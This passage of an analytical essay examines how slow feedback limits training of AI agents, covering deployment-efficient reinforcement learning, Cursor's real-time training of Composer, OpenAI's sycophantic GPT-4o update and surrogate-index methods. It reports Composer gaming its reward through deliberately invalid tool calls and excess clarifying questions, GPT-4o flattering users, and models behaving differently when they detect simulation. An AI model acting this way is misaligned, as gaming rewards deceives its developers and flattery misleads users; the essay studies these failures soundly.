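In a long task, more attempts per cycle can reduce the number of cycles an agent needs, but it takes far more attempts. In the maze, ten times as many attempts get the agent through only one more door per deployment. Raising the number of attempts per deployment from 1 million to 100 million lowers the formula's result from 12.5 deployments to 10. Halving it to 6.25 takes 100 trillion attempts per deployment, 100 million times the original number. Learning the whole maze in a single deployment would take about 10^98 attempts.

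Large batches also take time to collect. If the company completes 10,000 tasks a day and each result takes 60 days, the shorthand formula gives these minimum times for the same example:

| Rollouts per deployment | Time to collect them | Deployments needed | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2.4 hours | 20 | 1,200 days |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 16.7 | 1,020 days |
| 100,000 | 10 days | 14.3 | 1,000 days |
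| 1,000,000 | 100 days | 12.5 | 2,000 days |

A company facing such a maze should therefore stop collecting after a few days and start the next cycle. The formula gives only a minimum, though, so 10,000 rollouts may not be enough to learn from, and noisy results would be a reason to use larger batches.

More cycles can greatly reduce the number of attempts. For one of their methods, Huang and colleagues calculated how many rollouts per deployment are sufficient. Tripling the number of deployments, from about 2dH to about 6dH, reduces this from growing as H⁹d⁶ to growing as H⁵d^3.6. With a horizon (H) of 100 and a dimension (d) of 10, that is a reduction by a factor of about 25 billion. Adding deployments beyond 6dH reduces it much less.

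*Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that even in some problems without a maze, the number of batches must grow with the dimension d to keep the amount of data manageable. The growth may be very slow, since the proven minimum is of order log log d.

A company that wants to learn in few cycles may also have to accept more failures along the way. In *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Qiao and Wang (2022) found a method that needs only H deployments and close to the smallest possible number of rollouts. But they showed that no method can have both minimal regret and few deployments of equal size. With ten equal deployments, an agent that hasn't learned anything yet does the first tenth of the work. Keeping regret low requires a tiny first batch, as in the three-batch schedule above.

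### What an agent knows before it starts

In the maze, the agent knows nothing about any door, and finding one gives no hint about the next. But a language model trained on millions of programs already gives the right action a high probability at most steps of a billing change.

Researchers measure this kind of prior knowledge with a coverage coefficient. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) defines it for a policy π and a better policy π* as

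coverage coefficient = average of π*(a | s) ÷ π(a | s), over the actions that π* takes

If the better policy always takes one particular action and the current policy takes it 1% of the time, the coefficient is 100, and the agent needs about 100 attempts to try that action once. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, a language model must either draw roughly as many responses as the coefficient or search through possible policies, which takes exponentially long.

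If a whole attempt at a 100-step task counts as one response, an agent that picks the right action 10% of the time at each step has a coefficient of 10^100. At 90% per step, the coefficient is about 38,000, so a million attempts in the first deployment would include about 26 complete successes. The agent could then learn from entire successful attempts without having to work its way forward through the task.

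Replacing the ten equally likely doors with a probability p of the right choice gives a rough idea of how prior knowledge reduces the number of cycles. In the formula, 1/p takes the place of d. With 100 steps and a million rollouts per deployment:

| Chance of the right choice at each step | Steps learned per deployment | Deployments needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 8 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 27 | 3.8 |
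| 80% | 83 | 1.2 |
| 90% | All 100 | 1 |

This is only an illustration, but it suggests that a task's length matters much less than how much of it is unfamiliar. An agent's knowledge is also uneven. Suppose it gets 90 of the 100 steps right nearly every time but has only a 1% chance of getting each of the other ten right, because they depend on how this company's customers react. A million attempts are enough to get through about three of those ten steps, so the agent needs about four deployments, however good it is at the other 90.

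In the maze, every attempt also starts at the entrance. Huang and colleagues note that far fewer deployments may be enough if attempts start from situations spread across the whole task, though they consider this too strong an assumption to rely on. An established company may be able to rely on it, because it already has customers in their first, sixth and eleventh months and can put the agent to work on all of them at once. Within 60 days it has evidence about every stage. But the customers now in their eleventh month got there under the company's earlier staff, and those who get there under the agent may behave differently.

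Mistakes in real work don't always block later steps, either. A customer who receives a confusing first invoice often stays long enough to receive a renewal notice, so the agent can learn about both from the same customer. The bound matters mainly when early failure ends the task, as in a sales negotiation that never gets past the first meeting.

### How many rounds experiments have taken

Experiments with pretrained models have usually needed few rounds. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, discussed earlier, found that four rounds of new data worked about as well as a thousand for mathematics problems. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) describes a language model that plans a robot's actions. The developers kept its weights fixed while it completed 384 attempts, trained it on the results and repeated this nine times. They chose the version from the sixth round, which had been trained on 2,304 attempts. If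 each round had taken 60 days, that version would have been ready in about a year.

In *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model turned written feedback into policies for matching users' preferences. It reached its final policy within five rounds on most tasks, but took nine on rating prediction. Larger batches of feedback made the policies more stable, because each update depended less on the particular examples in its batch.

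Several rounds of data collection and updates still work better than a single large one. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compares ways of dividing the same training of a pretrained robot policy. Alternating between collecting data and updating the policy gave better results than collecting all the data first and then doing all the updates. The gains levelled off as the rounds became more frequent, and the developers settled on ten rounds. Additional attempts helped less and less, and too many updates could make the policy worse.

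These numbers are close to what a company with a 60-day delay could complete in one or two years. But common training methods aren't designed to use few cycles. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from stored data, notes that under certain conditions a learner needs to change its policy only about log T times while it collects T samples, or roughly 14 times for a million samples. Current algorithms change it almost continuously, and developers who can get a result in seconds have had little reason to change it less often.

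The experiments also used tasks that stayed the same from round to round, whereas corrections to deployed software can introduce new faults. Suppose an agent starts with 1,000 kinds of fault, each cycle reveals and corrects all of them, and one correction in five creates a new kind. The number falls to 200 after one cycle and below one after five, which take ten months at 60 days each. If four corrections in five create a new kind, getting below one takes 31 cycles, or about five years.

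## Training on quick user reactions instead of final outcomes

Cursor can update its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours because it rewards what users do soon after an edit, without waiting to see how the code turns out. At that pace, the 31 rounds of correction that take five years with 60-day outcomes would take less than a week. Cursor calls its method real-time reinforcement learning and first used it on Tab, its code-completion tool. Jackson and colleagues described the Composer version in March 2026.

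### Cursor's five-hour cycle

During a training cycle, the editor on each user's computer records what they do with the output of the current version of Composer, and Cursor's servers turn those records into rewards. One cycle draws on billions of tokens from these interactions. Cursor then uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights and tests the new version to check that it hasn't become much worse at anything. If it passes, Cursor releases it through Auto, the setting that lets the editor pick the model.

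Cursor keeps the exact reward secret. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, would say only that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about a particular output. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes two such signs, which Cursor uses to compare versions of its harness. The first is the share of the agent's code that remains in the user's files after fixed intervals. For the second, a language model reads the user's next message to judge whether they were satisfied. A user who moves on to the next feature probably was, while one who pastes in an error report probably wasn't.

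The billing change described earlier would have scored well on these signals, because its faults were discovered too late to affect the score.

Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but these don't include a simulated user. Jackson and colleagues write that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it, and that models built to imitate users add errors. Cassano says that models also sometimes detect a simulated environment and behave differently there.

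However, live training can't replace simulation. Cassano points out that people won't use a bad agent, so it would get no feedback to learn from. Cursor therefore teaches Composer reasoning and tool use in simulation first. Simulated training is also faster. A step took 5 to 15 minutes for Composer 2, so 20 to 60 steps would fit into one five-hour live cycle.

### Why Cursor wants fresh data and large batches

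Cursor trains each update entirely or almost entirely on reactions to the version it is updating. Jackson and colleagues do this to avoid the general problems of stale data, and also to avoid pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Suppose users dislike Composer's long explanations, and an update shortens them to a length users like. If the next update trains on the same complaints, it will shorten the explanations again, possibly too much. Reactions to the new version would show that the problem was already solved.

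Cassano told Sequoia Capital that live training is inefficient because the processors sit idle for long periods while users produce fresh data.

Reactions are also noisy, so the batches have to be large. The standard formula for comparing two rates gives an idea of the numbers involved. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level,

sessions per version ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

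where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of sessions in which the user is dissatisfied. If an update lowers the share from 10% to 9.69%, which is about the size of improvement that Cursor reported, the formula gives roughly 140,000 sessions for each version. A company with 1,000 sessions a day would need more than nine months for the comparison, even though every reaction arrives within an hour.

Training updates don't have to pass such a test, but the same noise makes their direction less accurate. A five-hour cycle is therefore practical only for a product with very heavy use. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, each of which would supply only a small share of the reactions.

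### What the results for Composer 1.5 measure

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time:

| Measure | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Agent's edits that persist in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

Because both groups used the editor over the same period, outside events should have affected them equally, so the training probably caused the improvement. The gains in quality are small. For example, if the percentages are relative and 80 of every 100 edits used to persist, about 82 would now. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the margins of error or the time an edit must survive to count as persistent.

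That time matters because, in the study by Rahman and colleagues, the difference between agents' code and human code became clear only after 90 days. The billing agent's renewal code would have counted as persistent for a year.

The shorter response time is the most certain benefit, because users get it as soon as the answer arrives. But an agent can also save time by skipping a check whose value appears only later. There is no sign in the results that Composer skipped such checks, but the results wouldn't show it if it had.

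Cursor could find out by counting the bugs traced to each group's edits after 90 days. Updates could continue in the meantime, but at one every five hours, the results would apply to a version 432 updates old.

### How Composer gamed its reward

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking, in which Composer earned better scores without doing better work. Both came from gaps in how Cursor calculated the reward.

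The first gap involved tool calls, the requests an agent makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing.

Suppose a satisfied user counts as +1 and a dissatisfied one as −1, and the agent has a 30% chance of success on some task. An honest attempt scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken call effectively scores 0 because it is missing from the data. Training makes the actions in failed attempts less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, the other actions become more likely, including the broken call. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

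The second gap was that Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This was harder to spot because such questions are often useful. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. Suppose an edit scores 1 if it pleases the user and −1 if it doesn't. An edit to unfamiliar billing code with a 40% chance of pleasing the user then scores −0.2 on average, while a question scores 0.

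Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and without a correction the agent would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize how often the agent edited. Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula, but in this example a penalty of 0.3 for an unnecessary question would be enough to make the risky edit the better choice.

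### What users notice in time

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training offers more opportunities for reward hacking than simulation does, because every part of the system that collects and scores reactions can have flaws that an agent can exploit. But they argue that live training also makes the hacking harder to hide. An agent that cheats in simulation just gets a higher score, they reason, whereas real users complain when their work isn't done, and those complaints alert developers to each attempted hack.

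This is a fair point about broken tool calls, since a user can see that the task wasn't done, but it fits the clarifying questions less well. Cursor caught those by watching how often Composer made edits, while the reward calculated from users' behaviour was encouraging them. Live use helped because it gave the company something to measure besides the reward.

Users also can't complain about a fault before they notice it. If Composer started skipping tests of annual renewals, it would finish sooner, users would be just as happy an hour later, and the reward would favour the habit. If the first complaint came after five weeks, Cursor would by then have released up to 168 more updates, any of which might have strengthened the habit.

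Users sometimes notice a fault and like it. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

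OpenAI blames the ratings only in part. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

User reactions misled OpenAI a second time when it decided whether to release the update. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor check on the reward because both relied on similar evidence.

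OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, and by Sunday it could see a fault that the A/B test had missed. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Composer's system could make about 14 updates in three days, enough for a similar fault to grow considerably before anyone stepped in.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would make the reward more accurate, but training would again have to wait for delayed results. If a company defines satisfaction as a user's opinion after 30 days, it can complete at most 12 training cycles a year in which each cycle builds on the results of the last, unless it can predict that opinion from earlier signals.

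OpenAI's other remedies don't require a long wait. The company added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good. But developers can write tests only for faults they know about, and quick reactions won't reveal unknown faults if users are content.

### Other products that use quick reactions

Tab, Cursor's code completion tool, gets feedback even faster than Composer. It suggests the next few words or lines, and the user accepts or ignores the suggestion within seconds. In September 2025 Cursor reported that live reinforcement learning had produced a Tab model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

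If the increase in the acceptance rate is relative, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the gain came from showing users fewer unwanted ones. If users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, the number they ignored would have fallen from 70 to about 49. A quick reaction is a good measure of whether a suggestion interrupted the user, but a weaker measure of whether the accepted code was right.

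SWE-check, a bug-finding agent, uses quick reactions for a narrower purpose. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes how the companies Cognition and Applied Compute trained it. The agent examines an old code change in which developers later found and fixed bugs, and the training program compares its findings with those bugs. The agent gets its score as soon as it finishes, even though the developers may have taken months to find some of the bugs.

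User behaviour came in during a second, much shorter phase of training, when the developers wanted to make the agent faster. Cognition had recorded how long people waited before they switched away from an early internal version. The developers used these times to set a penalty for slow answers:

penalty at time t ≈ share of users who have switched away by time t

If 30% of users leave within 20 seconds, an answer that takes 20 seconds gets a penalty of about 0.3. Applying this penalty from the start worked worse, because the agent could become extremely fast while missing real bugs. Even in the second phase, pushing for more speed eventually reduced accuracy, so the developers had to choose where to stop.

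The finished agent was about ten times as fast as leading general models. Feng and colleagues also compared it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when an agent misses bugs or raises false alarms. Training closed the agent's gap with Opus from 0.09 to zero on tasks like those in training, and narrowed it from 0.49 to 0.29 on bugs from Cognition's own code, which the agent had never seen.

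People can also use quick reactions to choose changes to an agent's harness, without training its weights. At Cursor, Heule and Katz tested a more expensive model for summarizing the agent's context and dropped it because quality hardly changed. Yee reports in *Improved token efficiency for longer agent runs* that Cursor removed about 66% of its standing instructions to the agent. Together with several other changes, this cut users' token costs by 7% without reducing quality. Cursor judged quality partly by tool errors and how much people used the agent, so the comparison covers only effects that appeared during the tests.

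### Longer tasks and slower reactions

When Jackson and colleagues wrote about Composer, most interactions were short and the agent got feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expected agents to take on longer tasks in the background and users to return every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

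Later and rarer feedback lengthens the waiting and collection stages of the cycle. Suppose that Composer's five-hour cycle consists of one hour of waiting for reactions, two of collecting them, and two of training and testing. If users instead responded after eight hours and gave a tenth as many reactions, collecting the same number would take 20 hours. The cycle would grow to 30 hours, and the number of cycles per year would fall from 1,752 to 292.

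Clearer feedback could make up for some of this. If a reaction matches the user's real opinion with probability q and is otherwise the opposite, the number of reactions needed is roughly proportional to

1 ÷ (2q − 1)²

Raising q from 60% to 90% cuts the number of reactions needed by a factor of 16, so a tenth as many would still be enough, and collection would take no longer than before. But Cassano notes that longer attempts also make credit assignment harder.

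Cassano also expected the live cycle to get longer. Cursor was shortening it to keep training stable while the team worked out the right settings, but planned to extend it again for longer tasks.

Cursor's agents have since begun to take on those longer tasks. Yee wrote in September 2026 that they now work for longer and carry more context from step to step. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reported that SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in August. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the product became Grok Build at the end of November.

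Cursor's newer models also learn from recorded user behaviour. Cursor and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit, jointly trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data, including developers' interactions with agents. For Grok 4.7, Cursor used a longer reinforcement learning run and gave more weight to problems that take many hours. If an agent needs ten hours for each attempt, training in which each cycle depends on the last can complete at most 876 cycles a year, even with instant scoring. That is half as many as Composer's five-hour loop with real users can complete.

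## Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Cursor rewards quick reactions in their own right, but a company that cares about annual renewals can use early behaviour to predict them. It can look at past customers whose renewal decisions it already knows, find which early behaviour usually came before a renewal, and score each new customer by the predicted chance of renewing. If 30 days of behaviour are enough for a good prediction, the company can complete up to 12 cycles a year instead of one, with each cycle building on the results of the last.

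Medical researchers call this kind of early measurement a surrogate. A trial of a heart drug might measure cholesterol after a few months because waiting for heart attacks would take years.

### The surrogate index

One early measurement seldom captures everything that matters, so economists combine several into a single prediction, which they call a surrogate index. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, define it as

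Ỹ = E_H[Y | S, X]

Y is the late outcome, S is the set of early measurements, X is what the company knew about the customer beforehand, and H is the set of past cases. The index is the average late outcome of past customers with the same background and early measurements.

Suppose the billing company assigns 2,000 similar new customers at random to two versions of its agent. After 30 days it checks whether each customer is still using the product and whether they have complained:

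| Customer after 30 days | Share of such customers who renewed in the past | Customers with the old agent | Customers with the new agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active, no complaint | 90% | 600 | 650 |
| Active, complained | 70% | 100 | 150 |
| Inactive, no complaint | 50% | 250 | 150 |
| Inactive, complained | 20% | 50 | 50 |
| Predicted renewals | | 745 | 775 |

The new agent scores three percentage points higher on the index. On complaints alone, the old agent would have looked better, with 150 compared with the new agent's 200. To train the agent, the company could use each customer's predicted chance as the reward, such as 0.9 for an active customer who hasn't complained.

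The index also varies less than actual renewals do. A renewal counts as 0 or 1, with a variance of about 0.19 among the old agent's customers, while the predicted chances have a variance of about 0.044. If the prediction is sound, the company needs less than a quarter as many customers for an equally precise comparison.

### What the prediction assumes

The first assumption, called surrogacy, is that the agent affects the late outcome only through the early measurements. Suppose a fault makes the new agent charge the wrong price at renewal, which drives away a tenth of the customers who would otherwise have stayed. The fault doesn't show in the first 30 days, so the index still predicts 775 renewals. The actual number is about 698, fewer than the old agent's 745.

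This assumption often fails for deployed agents because they keep working after the early measurements end. A customer who is happy on day 30, for example, will deal with the agent for another eleven months.

The second assumption, comparability, is that the old relationship between early measurements and late outcomes still holds. Suppose the new agent sends reminder emails, and 100 of its 650 active customers without complaints logged in only because of them. Those customers are no more committed than inactive ones, so they renew 50% of the time instead of 90%. The new agent gets 735 renewals, and relying on the index again leads to choosing the wrong version.

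Yang and colleagues consider the assumptions strong and often not exactly true, but they prove that a weaker condition is enough for choosing between actions. The index must identify the better action for each kind of customer, but its estimate of how much better can be wrong. In the example, it could overstate the new agent's lead by up to 30 renewals without changing the choice. The condition is most likely to hold when an action helps some customers a lot and does nothing for the rest. If many effects are close to zero, even a small error can reverse the choice.

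### Newspaper discounts

Yang and colleagues tested the method at *The Boston Globe*, whose publisher partly funded the research. In August 2018 the newspaper cut the price for 806 of about 45,000 digital subscribers from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. It chose them partly at random, with higher odds for those who seemed likely to cancel. The aim was to learn which subscribers should get such a discount to maximize long-run revenue.

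The researchers recorded six months of each subscriber's payments and reading. They used the records of earlier subscribers to predict revenue over 18 months, and used the predictions to choose who should get the discount. After the 18 months, they chose again using the real revenue and compared the two sets of choices.

The choices based on predictions earned $8 less per subscriber than those based on real revenue. The 95% confidence interval runs from $24 less to $5 more, so the difference could be due to chance. The two methods made the same choice for 72% of subscribers. Choices based on early revenue alone were not detectably better than giving nobody a discount, whether they used one month of revenue or six. This is probably because the discount costs about $15.50 in its first eight weeks and pays off only through subscribers who stay longer.

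An index built on one month of data also failed to beat giving nobody a discount. The discount was still running then, so no subscriber had yet reacted to the return of the full price. With two months or more, the index did better. An early window therefore has to include the event that could prompt customers to leave, which for an annual contract may be the renewal itself.

This is encouraging, but the test could have missed a sizeable loss because few subscribers received the discount and the comparison depends on the 28% about whom the methods disagreed. Yang and colleagues estimate the gain from the *Globe*'s two experiments at $4–5 million over three years, but that figure comes from the index's own predictions.

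The method cut the wait from 18 months to six, which would allow two cycles a year, each using the results of the last, instead of two every three years. The relationship between subscribers and their responses may change even within six months. When the *Globe* ran its second experiment in July 2019, Yang and colleagues found some evidence that it had changed, and they based their next set of choices on the new data alone.

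### Two job-training programmes

Trials of social programmes provide longer tests because researchers followed participants for years. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (Lal, Imbens and Hull, 2026) uses a trial of GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. The records cover 36 quarters, or nine years, and the late outcome was employment in the final year.

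The simplest forecast, which assumes that the average effect over the first 32 quarters will continue, fell outside the 95% confidence interval of the real effect. A surrogate index came closer, and it improved when Lal and colleagues used 32 quarters of data instead of 16 and added earnings and welfare payments to past employment. But 32 quarters are eight of the nine years, so the better forecast shortened the wait by only about a year.

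Extra measurements helped because each is a noisy sign of something nobody observes directly, such as how employable a person is or how satisfied a customer is. Noise makes the predicted effect too small. In the simplest case that Lal and colleagues analyse, where the errors are independent and equally large,

share of the true effect recovered = k ÷ (k + noise ÷ signal)

where k is the number of measurements, and noise and signal are variances. If the noise is three times the signal, one measurement recovers 25% of the effect, nine recover 75% and 27 recover 90%. The method of combining them matters too. In the GAIN data, ordinary regression did not improve with more measurements. Ridge regression did, because it keeps the weight on each measurement small and so relies less on chance patterns.

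In the simplest case, noise shrinks an effect without reversing it. A more serious error can arise when an action makes early results look worse. Job Corps trains disadvantaged young people in the United States, and a large trial offered places at random. In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) used earnings and employment in the second and third years to predict fourth-year results. They split the records at random into two parts, then hid the fourth-year results in one and who had been offered a place in the other. The random split made the two parts comparable, so only a failure of surrogacy could bias the result.

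| Effect of the offer in year four | Real trial | Standard surrogate index | Hung and Chen's method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly earnings | +$15.30 | +$7.05 | +$16.43 |
| Share of weeks employed, in percentage points | +2.87 | +0.80 | +3.50 |

The standard index recovered less than half of the effect on earnings and less than a third of the effect on employment. Trainees earn less at first because they are in class instead of at work. In general, low early earnings often go with lower ability and low earnings later, so the index predicted lower later earnings for trainees, even though their early earnings were low partly because they were investing time in training.

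The same error could occur with a billing agent. Suppose a new version spends much of its first month writing tests and finishes fewer jobs. If slow work by earlier versions was usually poor, the index would penalize the new version for time spent on tests that prevent faults later.

Hung and Chen correct the bias by using two more indirect signs of ability: whether each person has a school-equivalency certificate and whether English is their first language. Their estimates are much closer to the real effects, but their standard errors are two to three times as large as those of the standard index. The 95% interval for weekly earnings is roughly $1 to $32.

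The standard index did get the direction right, which would be enough to decide whether to offer a free programme. But if the programme cost $10 a week per participant, the index would wrongly suggest it wasn't worth the money.

### Updating a prediction every day

A company can keep updating its prediction of a late outcome as data comes in, rather than relying on a single early date. At Spotify, the late outcome is the number of days on which someone listens to a podcast in the two months after discovering it. This number builds up day by day, so the method in *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) starts with an estimate and a stated uncertainty for each new show and revises both every day.

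The starting belief comes from older shows whose full outcomes are known. Those shows also reveal how strongly listening on one day predicts listening on later days. With enough listeners, the update from a single early measurement is

new estimate = old estimate + ρ × (spread of late results ÷ spread of early results) × (early result − expected early result)

remaining uncertainty = spread of late results × √(1 − ρ²)

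where ρ is the correlation between early and late results across shows, and the spreads are standard deviations.

Suppose past shows averaged 3.5 listening days over two months, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and 1.0 return days in the first week, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The correlation between the two measures is 0.8. If a new show gets 1.4 return days in its first week, the estimate of its two-month listening days rises to 3.5 + 0.8 × (1.5 ÷ 0.4) × (1.4 − 1.0) = 4.7, and the standard deviation of that estimate falls from 1.5 to 0.9.

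The method uses that uncertainty to decide what to recommend, through Thompson sampling. Each time, it draws a random value from its belief about every show and recommends the show with the highest value. If it had to choose between the show with the promising first week and an untested show with the starting belief of 3.5 ± 1.5, it would still recommend the untested show about a quarter of the time, so it would keep looking for something better.

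Podcast listening was predictable early. With many listeners per show, eight days of data explained half of the variation between shows, and a month explained 95%. McDonald and colleagues then ran simulations on real listening records for 200 shows. A method that waited for full outcomes learned nothing for the first 60 days. Another, which used only whether listeners came back on the second day, did well for about a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on a few shows that did well only on that measure. The method with daily updates did nearly as well as a hypothetical method that received every full outcome immediately.

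### The value of progressive feedback

Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, a longer paper with the same title, calculate how much early signals can reduce regret. Their measure, the value of progressive feedback, is the amount of information that unfinished outcomes add about a show's true quality, beyond what finished outcomes already provide. For beliefs that follow a normal distribution,

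value = ½ × ln(variance without the early data ÷ variance with it)

Apart from a small rounding term, their bound on regret is then

regret ≤ e^(−value) × bound on regret when waiting for full outcomes

If early data carry no information, the value is zero and the bound is the usual one for delayed results, while early data that predict the outcome perfectly give the same bound as having no delay. For shows with many listeners and no full outcomes yet, eight days of data would multiply the bound by √0.5, or 0.71, and a month of data by √0.05, or 0.22. A company can estimate the value from its old records before it builds anything, and use the estimate to decide whether 30 days of customer behaviour are worth using.

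Daily updates help most when the options keep changing. Zhang and colleagues simulated a catalogue of 60 shows in which a new show replaced the oldest every day. Waiting for full outcomes never helped, because each show left the catalogue just as its results came in. Updating daily led to less than half the regret of either competing method. A company that replaces its agent's base model every few months is in a similar position, since its late outcomes come from an agent it no longer uses.

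Spotify also tried the idea in a two-month A/B test involving hundreds of millions of people. The test covered one row of recommendations on the home page, which contains only podcasts new to the user. Both versions ranked shows by the chance that the user would try them multiplied by the listening expected afterwards. The control version estimated that listening only from people who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, and gave newer shows a standard value. The treatment version also updated its estimates with data from people whose 60 days were not yet over.

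| Change per recommendation seen | Recently released shows | All shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New podcasts tried | Nearly +30% | Slightly lower |
| Days of listening over 60 days | Over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | Over +50% | Over +10% |

This experiment is the strongest evidence here that predictions can replace waiting, because Spotify assigned users at random and measured the real 60-day outcome. Both versions showed about the same number of recommendations, so the gain came from choosing better shows. The tested version ranked shows by their estimates, without Thompson sampling, so the result supports the daily predictions but doesn't test deliberate exploration.

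Podcasts suit the method unusually well. The first week of listening is part of the 60-day total, whereas a customer's first week with a billing system isn't part of the renewal. Unlike an agent in training, a podcast also doesn't adapt to get a better prediction.

Coding agents can use early signals on a much shorter timescale. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (Luan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts an agent's internal activity while it works, to keep it from overthinking or acting too hastily. Before every turn, a hint predicts how well each of eight settings would work. The task's result, available as soon as the task ends, then corrects the hints. The bound on regret is lower when the hints are more accurate. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the agent solved 65%, compared with 62% (15 fewer problems) for the best fixed setting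 and 55% without any adjustment.

### How often early results point the wrong way

Online platforms often have to predict late outcomes from early ones, because they run thousands of experiments a year and most are too short to measure what the company wants. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities largely agreed that an effect seldom changes sign between the short and the long run. In 200 tests at Netflix, launch decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months of data 95% of the time. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it couldn't find one experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

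The exceptions have a pattern. Most of those that Sigerson and colleagues list involve the quality of what users see:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube gave "trashy" or tabloid-style videos a lower rank | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
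| Facebook sent users only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

The participants also named games that charge players so heavily that they leave, and some experiments with prices.

These exceptions matter more for agents than their rarity suggests, because people use an agent for the quality of its work and often can't judge that quality at first. If an agent misunderstands requests, users have to write more messages, and a measure of early activity would count this as success, much as in Bing's case. The Netflix figure also compares two weeks with two months, so it provides little evidence about whether a month's results predict a renewal after a year.

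Effects change in size more often than in direction. When Pinterest added notification badges to its app, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. At Pandora, a music service, the effects of changing the number of adverts could more than double between two months and a year. Such shifts matter whenever a change has drawbacks to weigh against its benefits.

The participants found that for many decisions, the early value of a measure predicts its later value about as well as an elaborate index does, and managers trust it more because they can see why it moved. It works less well for rare events such as travel bookings, where a company needs other signs of what customers intend. Annual renewals pose the same problem, because there are none to measure in a customer's first month.

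Predictions learned by observing customers can be misleading. People with a lot of free time may use a service heavily this week and next year, but getting other people to use it more this week won't give them free time next year. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, several methods that tried to correct for such differences between customers still gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign.

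Long experiments avoid this problem because the company causes the early change itself. But a company needs at least as many long experiments as the index has measurements, and few platforms have enough. The experiments they do have are also a biased sample, because teams stop a test early when it is going badly and so rarely learn the long-run effects of changes that start badly.

An index's narrow confidence intervals can also be misleading, because they account for chance variation but not for errors in the assumptions. A company might therefore be most confident in a prediction when the relationship between early and late outcomes has changed.

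### The first predictions need real outcomes

An index can't predict annual renewals until some customers have reached their renewal date. An established company may have years of records, but those records come from customers served by people or older agents. A company with a new kind of product has to wait a year before it can make its first prediction.

Spotify's results depended heavily on such records, because early data are useful only when you already know what they usually lead to. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the belief learned from past shows with an uninformative one, the daily updates did about as badly as waiting 60 days.

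Checking the index takes as long as building it. If the company trains its agent every month on predicted renewals, it will have made about twelve updates before it can compare the first month's predictions with actual renewals. An error in the index may have affected all twelve updates.

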